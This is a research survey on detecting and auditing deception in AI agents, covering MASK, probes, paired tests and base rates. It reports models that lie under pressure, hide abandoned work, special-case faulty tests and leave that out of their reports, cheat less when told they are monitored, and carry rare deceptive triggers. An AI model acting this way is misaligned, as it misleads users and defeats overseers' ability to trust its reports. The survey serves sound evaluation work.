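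The standard is easy to apply but doesn't cover misleading by omission. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. Then it marked the task complete and told the user only about the additions. What it said about the additions was true, but the omission misled the user. Evans and colleagues intended their standard to be narrower than full truthfulness, so this case shows a limit of the standard but doesn't refute it.

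Other tests compare a model's statements with its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. For each of 1,500 examples, they give the model a "pressure prompt" that describes a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, plus two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They do not count evasive answers as lies.

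This separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model that repeats its own false belief under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Among the ten models in the published ranking, all from 2025 or earlier, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more.

MASK gives a verdict on each statement, but each verdict depends on several other outputs. MASK treats a belief as a pattern, a consistent set of answers to related questions. The verdict also assumes that the model still holds the belief under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this assumption can be wrong. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think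 the instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false answers were sincere.

Role-play causes a related problem. In one MASK example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the US President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was secure, but it wrote the scene as a novelist would, even describing the agent's rigid posture. MASK would score this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took the situation to be real, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play, and they found that models often admitted afterwards to having lied, but a model could also say this about a lie its character told.

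Even when a model clearly misleads someone, it may be following a simple reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly skeptical, the second explanation is more plausible. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no goal regarding what Alice believes. To find out, an auditor has to change the circumstances and see whether the output changes, which requires looking at a pattern of outputs rather than a single one.

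These objections matter more for a verdict on one answer than for a model's overall rate of lying. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and the automatic pipeline agreed with the manual result 86.4 percent of the time. If the pipeline errs in both directions, an average over 1,500 examples can still be about right. But when someone uses a single label to accuse a model of a particular lie, there is about a one in seven chance that a person checking that label would have rejected or changed it.

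### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of these numbers, that researchers train on examples labelled honest or dishonest. If probes worked well, an auditor could judge a single output without asking the model anything else.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested probes and other detectors in two settings. In the first, they instructed models to lie about facts the models knew. In the second, they trained 13 models to conceal a belief, then checked that the models held it. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, denied having any information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb.

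The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier applied to answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

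A fourth detector, another AI model that read the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues note that this score partly reflects how they chose the cases, because they kept only those in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also rechecked an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. After they corrected how the released code set its threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

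It isn't always clear what a probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and notes that several so-called deception probes were trained on examples of lying. Such a probe could miss the playlist agent, whose statement about the songs it had added was true. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the deception labels from their own tasks, but they ran the finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Their probes therefore detect something about how the transcripts read and provide no direct evidence of what was going on inside the agent that wrote them.

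When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 percent of turns, their probe for false claims caught only 18.9 percent of the transcripts that contained one. At 5 percent, it caught them all. But transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, 15 percent of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one at the 1 percent rate, and 56 percent would at the 5 percent rate. False alarms probably cluster in the same transcripts, which would lower both figures.

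Even an accurate detector has trouble judging single outputs if deception is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of deceptive outputs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 outputs are deceptive, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 189 flags, or 48 percent, are correct.

| Outputs that are deceptive | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
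|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

At a rate of 1 percent, anyone who treated each flag as proof would be wrong slightly more often than right. The detector is still a good filter, since a person who read the 189 flagged outputs would see 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. It can also estimate the overall rate of deception, even though it can't be trusted about any one output:

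rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

Here the estimate is (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 percent. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. If the real false-alarm rate were 1.5 percent, the same 189 flags would imply that only 0.44 percent of outputs were deceptive. Error rates measured on models that were told to lie could easily be off by more than that for models that learned to lie in training.

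### Judging patterns of outputs

Several definitions of AI deception require a pattern of outputs. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call an AI system deceptive if it systematically leads people into false beliefs and this serves some outcome other than the truth. They leave open whether AI systems have goals, and rely on the systematic connection between the false beliefs and the outcome to rule out coincidence. Their definition is close to Skyrms's definition for animals, and neither sets a minimum rate. The coding agent's false reports occur in a quarter of its failed runs, which sounds systematic, but they make up a very small share of all its reports.

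Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey called *AI Deception*, base their definition on theories of animal signaling. A signal is deceptive if the receiver ends up with a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably given that belief, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. As stated, this definition applies to a single signal. But to distinguish deception from *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up without any strategy, they use three tests that can't be applied to a single signal alone. The false signal must become more likely when it is more useful to the sender, recur in similar situations, and influence what receivers believe and do.

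Suppose a model invents a reference that pleases a user. Chen and colleagues call this an error that happens to be beneficial. If training then rewards such references until the model produces them whenever they would please someone, the behavior has become deception. The muddled seller likewise moves from error to deception as his untidy shelves become profitable. An auditor can apply their tests without settling whether models have intentions. The drawback is that the thousandth invented reference would be deceptive and the first would not, even if the two were identical and had the same effect on the user.

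Other researchers measure a pattern without classifying any output in it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Its "Bullshit Index" measures how indifferent a model is to the truth. A single report can't show indifference. An agent that reports success after every run could produce the same false report as one that reports success after every pass and a quarter of failures, but only the first is indifferent to the result. The index doesn't measure deception, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

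Agents that differ in this way can have the same overall rate of false reports. The coding agent fails in 5 percent of its runs and misreports 25 percent of those failures, so 1.25 percent of its runs end in a false report. A less capable agent that failed in 25 percent of its runs and misreported 5 percent of those failures would have the same overall rate, but it would be one-fifth as likely to misreport any given failure.

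### Changing only the state

The most direct way to separate honesty from competence is a *paired test*, which changes the state and keeps everything else the same. An auditor could prepare 40 coding tasks in two versions, one in which the tests can pass and one in which a test fails for a reason the agent can't fix. She runs the agent on both and counts how often it reports that the tests passed. The agent described here would report a pass in all 40 passing versions and in about 10 of the 40 failing ones. Those two rates are the part of its strategy that she needs. They describe a signal paired with a state, which is the level at which Skyrms, and Fallis and Lewis, define deception.

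From these rates and the frequency of failure, the auditor can calculate what a user learns from a report. In 10,000 runs, 9,500 pass and 500 fail. The agent reports "all tests passed" 9,625 times, and 125 of those reports, or 1.3 percent, are false. A user who hears this report lowers her estimate of the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.013. She is usually right to do so, but she is badly misled in the 125 failed runs that the agent reports as passing.

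The calculation also shows why checking ordinary outputs is inefficient. An auditor who picked reports at random would have to check 230 against the records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false "passed" report. If she arranged for the tests to fail, she would need only 11 runs for the same chance.

Published tests come close to this design. Ghosh used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that each have an ordinary version and others that no correct solution can pass. A pass normally indicates that the code works, but a pass on an impossible version can come only from cheating. The design fixes the state, so nobody has to judge what the model believed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 ordinary versions. It also passed 39 of 180 impossible ones, each time by writing code specifically to fit the faulty test.

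Ghosh then asked for a final report on the work. In all 55 instances of cheating by the study's three models, the report disclosed the special case the model had written. Without being asked, Sonnet and the larger Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 instances. The same behavior would therefore seem frank to a developer who routinely asks for a report but would mislead one who checks only whether the tests pass.

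The result also depends on whether the model is told it will be monitored. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, Sonnet's cheating on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 cases to 8. A paired test that mentions monitoring may therefore underestimate how often a model cheats without such a warning.

AgentDecept instead pairs each of its 477 tasks with a twin that removes the pressure on the agent, such as an order from someone in authority or a limit on how many searches it can make. Comparing the twins can show whether pressure makes misleading reports more common. It can't show whether the reports change with the facts, because the pairs vary only the pressure, not the result the agent has to report. An agent that always reported success would appear unaffected by pressure.

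Reports of failure may need much less checking than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, found nine final reports that the records did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In the seller's market, too, "fine" can mislead but silence is completely reliable.

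### How much a clean record establishes

A system may deceive even if a sample of its outputs contains no deception. A system that deceived in 1 percent of cases would show no deception in 300 randomly chosen cases about one time in twenty. So 300 clean cases rule out only rates above about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases approximates this upper limit. The limit is about 8 percent for Ghosh's small model, which hid no failures in 36 runs, and about 14 percent for the 21 admissions in AgentSWE.

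In AgentDecept, Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports in the 472 runs on which the judge reached a verdict. Even if those runs were a random, independent sample of its work, its true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, or 6,000 misleading reports in a million. The runs were not such a sample, because Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks to create pressure and based several of them on the same original task. The rate in ordinary use may well be lower, and the rate under kinds of pressure that the benchmark leaves out could be higher.

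Runs without a clear verdict add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues judged 7 of GPT-6 Astra's reports deceptive, which is 1.7 percent of the 405 runs with a clear verdict. Counting the other 72 runs, the rate would be 1.5 percent if all of them were honest and 17 percent if all were deceptive. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough to affect comparisons with other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of the nine models, at 25 percent of 459 clear verdicts.

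It also matters which cases the sample contains. In 300 random runs of the coding agent, tests would fail in only about 15. If the auditor found no false reports, she could conclude that at most about 1 percent of all runs end in one. But she would have seen only about 15 failed runs, so the agent could still be misreporting up to 18 percent of failures. To lower that limit to 1 percent, she would need 300 failed runs with no false reports.

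### Failed attempts and rare triggers

Suppose the agent reports that the tests passed, but the developer reruns them and sees the failure. The standard from Evans and colleagues still counts the report as a violation, because it doesn't depend on how listeners react. MASK would also count it as a lie if the agent believed that the tests had failed. The definition from Park and colleagues requires people to form false beliefs, so if developers checked every report, the agent would not count as deceptive, however often it misreported. Chen and colleagues require only a potential benefit, but they too require the receiver to form a mistaken belief.

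For an audit, it seems better to count what the system reports, whether or not anyone believes it, because one developer may be cautious and the next may not. A paired test does this automatically, but auditors who rely on complaints hear only about false reports that somebody has seen through. Yang and colleagues built their classification of unfaithful claims from cases in which a user challenged the agent and it then admitted the problem. These cases were reliable examples, but they left out every report that fooled its reader completely, so the team drew a separate random sample to measure how common unfaithful claims were.

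An attempt to deceive can fail because the agent is wrong about the facts. If the agent misreads the log, thinks that the tests failed and reports that they passed, its report may be true. An auditor who checks the report against the records will then find nothing wrong, but one who compares it with the agent's belief will classify it as a lie. The second verdict is the better one on the agent, though the user has no false information to correct.

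Deception is harder to audit by any method when its trigger is rare. Suppose a model misleads people only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in 1 request out of 10,000. A random sample of 300 requests has only a 3 percent chance of including it. A detector that examines every output could catch the deception, but with the error rates used above, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be right. A paired test works very well if the auditor knows the phrase, but otherwise it doesn't work at all. She also has to decide whether to report the rate of deception over all requests or only those with the phrase, the same comparison-group problem that arose with the seller's first-time buyers.

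A trigger that an auditor plants can also fail to reach the agent. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks in which an order from an authority had led Gemini 3.8 Flash to mislead the user, but scheduled the order for later in the run. When they scheduled it for turn 15, it arrived in only 9 of the 24 runs, because the agent had usually finished by then. Deception became less frequent, partly because the order never arrived in many runs. Four of the six remaining deceptive reports came from those runs.

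Checking outputs during use gives an auditor the best chance of finding a trigger that nobody has thought of, despite the many false alarms. Once someone has confirmed a single case, the auditor can recreate the situation and change one feature at a time to find out what triggered the output. One output can therefore lead her to a pattern that no random sample of practical size would have contained.

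### Matching the level to the decision

Someone who wants to correct one answer needs to know only whether it is true and complete, not what the agent's motives were or how it behaved elsewhere. The most useful tool is a comparison of the agent's report with its logs, which can now be largely automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector that extracts each claim from a report and looks for supporting evidence in the records. On 419 reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same AI model scored when just asked to find unfaithful claims. Sorting out an unfaithful claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time, so earlier detection would save some effort.

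Assigning responsibility depends on whether the report was true, whether the agent had seen the failure, and whether its developer knew that it tended to hide failures. If a company's own paired tests had shown that its agent misreports a quarter of failures, the company could hardly call the next false report an accident, even if nothing in that transcript suggested a habit. A pattern isn't enough by itself either, because an agent that often misreports failures may have made an honest mistake this time.

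Written reasoning is often the best evidence about a particular occasion. If the agent wrote "the tests failed, but I'll report that they passed", there is little left to dispute. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, and may be getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. At the least, investigators would have to rely more on how such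 a system behaves across many cases, even when they want to know what it did in one.

A decision about whether to release a system has to be based on its policy, because the outputs it will produce in use don't exist yet. The overall rate of false reports in testing is a poor guide, because it depends on both how often the agent misreports failures and how hard the test tasks are. Suppose the coding agent is used on harder projects, where tests fail in 30 percent of runs instead of 5 percent, and it still misreports a quarter of the failures. Out of 100,000 runs, 7,500 would end in a false report instead of 1,250, and nearly 10 percent of its "passed" reports would be false instead of 1.3 percent. An auditor who had measured the rate of false reports among failed runs could have predicted this before release, provided that the agent behaved the same way on harder work.
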